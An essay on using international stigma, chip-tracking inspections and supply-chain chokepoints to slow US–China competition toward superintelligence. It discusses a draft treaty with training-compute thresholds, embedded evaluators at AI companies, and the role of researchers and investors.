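Critics can protest outside OpenAI's offices, sue the company, publish leaked documents and ask legislators to ban its plans. They can do much less in China, where the government restricts protest and the press. Shame would therefore probably slow American companies first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only around six months.

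Advocates of racing often add that China would cheat on any agreement. This fear is reasonable because the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty and China's government is also secretive. But the same fear applies to any powerful rival. Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too, and Chinese officials could now point out that American companies have powerful models that outsiders can't examine.

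Considerable evidence suggests that China is willing to restrain its technology companies. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week, at a cost to some of its largest firms. These rules show that the government can quickly stop a profitable activity when it wants to, but they mostly protect the Communist Party's control over information and society, so they don't prove that its leaders fear superintelligence. Still, the Party's concern with control gives it an obvious reason to dislike AI that it might not be able to control.

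Some Chinese scientists have voiced the concern more directly. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist, and several colleagues joined Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Chinese scientists can also lose their standing by breaking international norms. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, and he seems to have expected acclaim. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him almost immediately. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos. The stigma against this work clearly existed in China as well as among Western scientists, and the Chinese state enforced it harshly.

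He was acting without his government's approval, however, and no national programme depended on his work, whereas China's leading AI developers have official support. A campaign in China would have to reach the officials and scientists who advise the leadership. Soviet physicists with foreign colleagues once played a similar role when they argued for limits on nuclear testing. Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI and still cheat on an agreement if they fear the United States more. Evidence of their concern is therefore a good reason to negotiate, but it doesn't remove the need for checks.

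### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, cooling equipment and often as much electricity as a city. Researchers can find it with satellite images, planning documents and power contracts, and they can estimate how many chips it holds from its power supply and chipmakers' sales. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

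Outsiders know even less about the training. Many proposed AI rules rely on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Outsiders had generally assumed more, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A 2023 American executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP as its main reporting threshold, so a similar rule might have missed most of these models, including some of the most capable in the world.

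Companies can also keep a finished model to themselves. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was considerably more capable than the best one the company had released. Critics who looked only at Anthropic's public products would have been judging work that was months old.

Some of this secrecy has started to ease. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He won praise for it, and on 30 November thezvi called on Anthropic to follow. Anthropic published its own figures four days later. It may have planned to anyway, but companies seem to care which of them looks more open. Greater openness could also intensify the race by showing each company how close its rivals are, as Armstrong and colleagues'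 model suggests.

Embedded evaluators, such as the six METR staff at Anthropic, could reduce this risk because they can learn a company's secrets without passing all of them to its competitors. Evaluators can test the company's unreleased models and compare its public statements with its own records. Kaplan wants such auditors to check measurements on models that outsiders can't access. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. Outsiders can't currently confirm a pause like that, but an embedded evaluator probably could.

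Evaluators' reports could make both stigma and praise more accurate. A company could prove that it had kept its promises, and if it had broken them, it could no longer dismiss its critics as uninformed. But evaluators are there only because the company invited them, and it can limit what they see and publish. A company planning something disgraceful would be unlikely to invite them, and no military laboratory in the United States or China has to admit them. Their presence may also make a company look respectable while it keeps building more dangerous models, unless they are free to say publicly that it should stop.

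### How inspections and stigma could strengthen each other

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows what a fuller system might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades. Countries would check one another mainly by tracking AI chips, and the rules would depend on how much computation a training run used:

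- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a new model
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval, and officials would monitor the training
- below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as their upper limit allows. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because improved methods get more out of the same computation each year.

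Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to move to a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would let more people use the chips with fewer inspections.

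The coalition would want to find even fairly small groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If half of that capacity went into useful training, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². A hundred hidden groups working together could in principle reach the upper limit in a week, although slow connections between them would make them much less efficient. Chip tracking would therefore be good at preventing enormous training runs but worse at catching many small ones.

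Research would be the hardest part to check. Developers could keep improving AI within the limits by finding better methods, so the agreement would also ban research that moves toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A scientist can do some of that research with a whiteboard and a few chips. To detect it, the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, and people are much more likely to help if they think the research is wrong. Stigma would therefore help inspectors where their equipment was least useful. It might not work quickly, since the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about seventeen years under the treaty banning such weapons before a senior scientist defected.

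Inspections would help stigma too, by making violators more likely to get caught. A training run above an agreed limit is much easier to condemn than "reckless" development. Inspections would also let an honest government answer false accusations. Perhaps most importantly, an American company could no longer excuse its own racing by claiming that Chinese companies were secretly doing the same.

A badly aimed stigma could make inspections harder. Inspectors need owners to declare their chips, and people tend to hide what they are ashamed of. Campaigners might avoid this by treating it as respectable to own a data centre but shameful to hide one. Similarly, a government could join the Chemical Weapons Convention in good standing if it declared its old stockpile and let inspectors watch it destroy the weapons.

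Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will is missing. They also list serious drawbacks. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might misuse the controls. A campaign that made racing disreputable could create some of the missing will, because politicians would have more to gain from an agreement and less to fear from accusations of weakness. But it would have to work faster than the campaign against chemical weapons did. The longer governments wait, the more chips spread around the world and the more capable each permitted training run becomes, so inspectors may lose the ability to enforce an agreement.

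### Chips, money and people

A landmine can cost as little as $3, and rebels can make one in a workshop. Frontier AI, by contrast, depends on equipment that very few companies can produce. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC needs chip-printing machines that only ASML in the Netherlands knows how to build.

This could give smaller countries more influence over AI than they had over cluster munitions. Norway could organize a ban without the United States, but it could not stop American factories from making the weapons. A Dutch government whose voters considered superintelligence shameful could limit ASML's exports. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because the United States asked it to. That decision helped the United States in the race. Restricting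 exports to both countries would be much harder, because the Dutch, like the Taiwanese, rely on American protection, and the United States would probably treat such a restriction as a hostile act.

AI companies also need more money from investors than the makers of cluster bombs ever did, which in principle makes them more sensitive to the kind of pressure that PAX organized against Textron. But investors depend heavily on the companies too. Norway's government investment fund, which won't invest in companies that make cluster bombs, holds large stakes in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the fund, partly because the government feared that existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in such companies over their business with Israel. If even Norway finds it too expensive to shun the largest technology companies,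 few other investors are likely to. Investors could more easily keep their shares and vote for specific limits on superintelligence.

Researchers may be easier to influence than investors. Perhaps a few thousand people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and many of them could easily find other work. They read the same criticism as everyone else, and some already agree with it. If enough of them refused to work on superintelligence, as most biologists refused to clone babies, companies could not quickly replace them. That pressure will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because companies will need fewer researchers.
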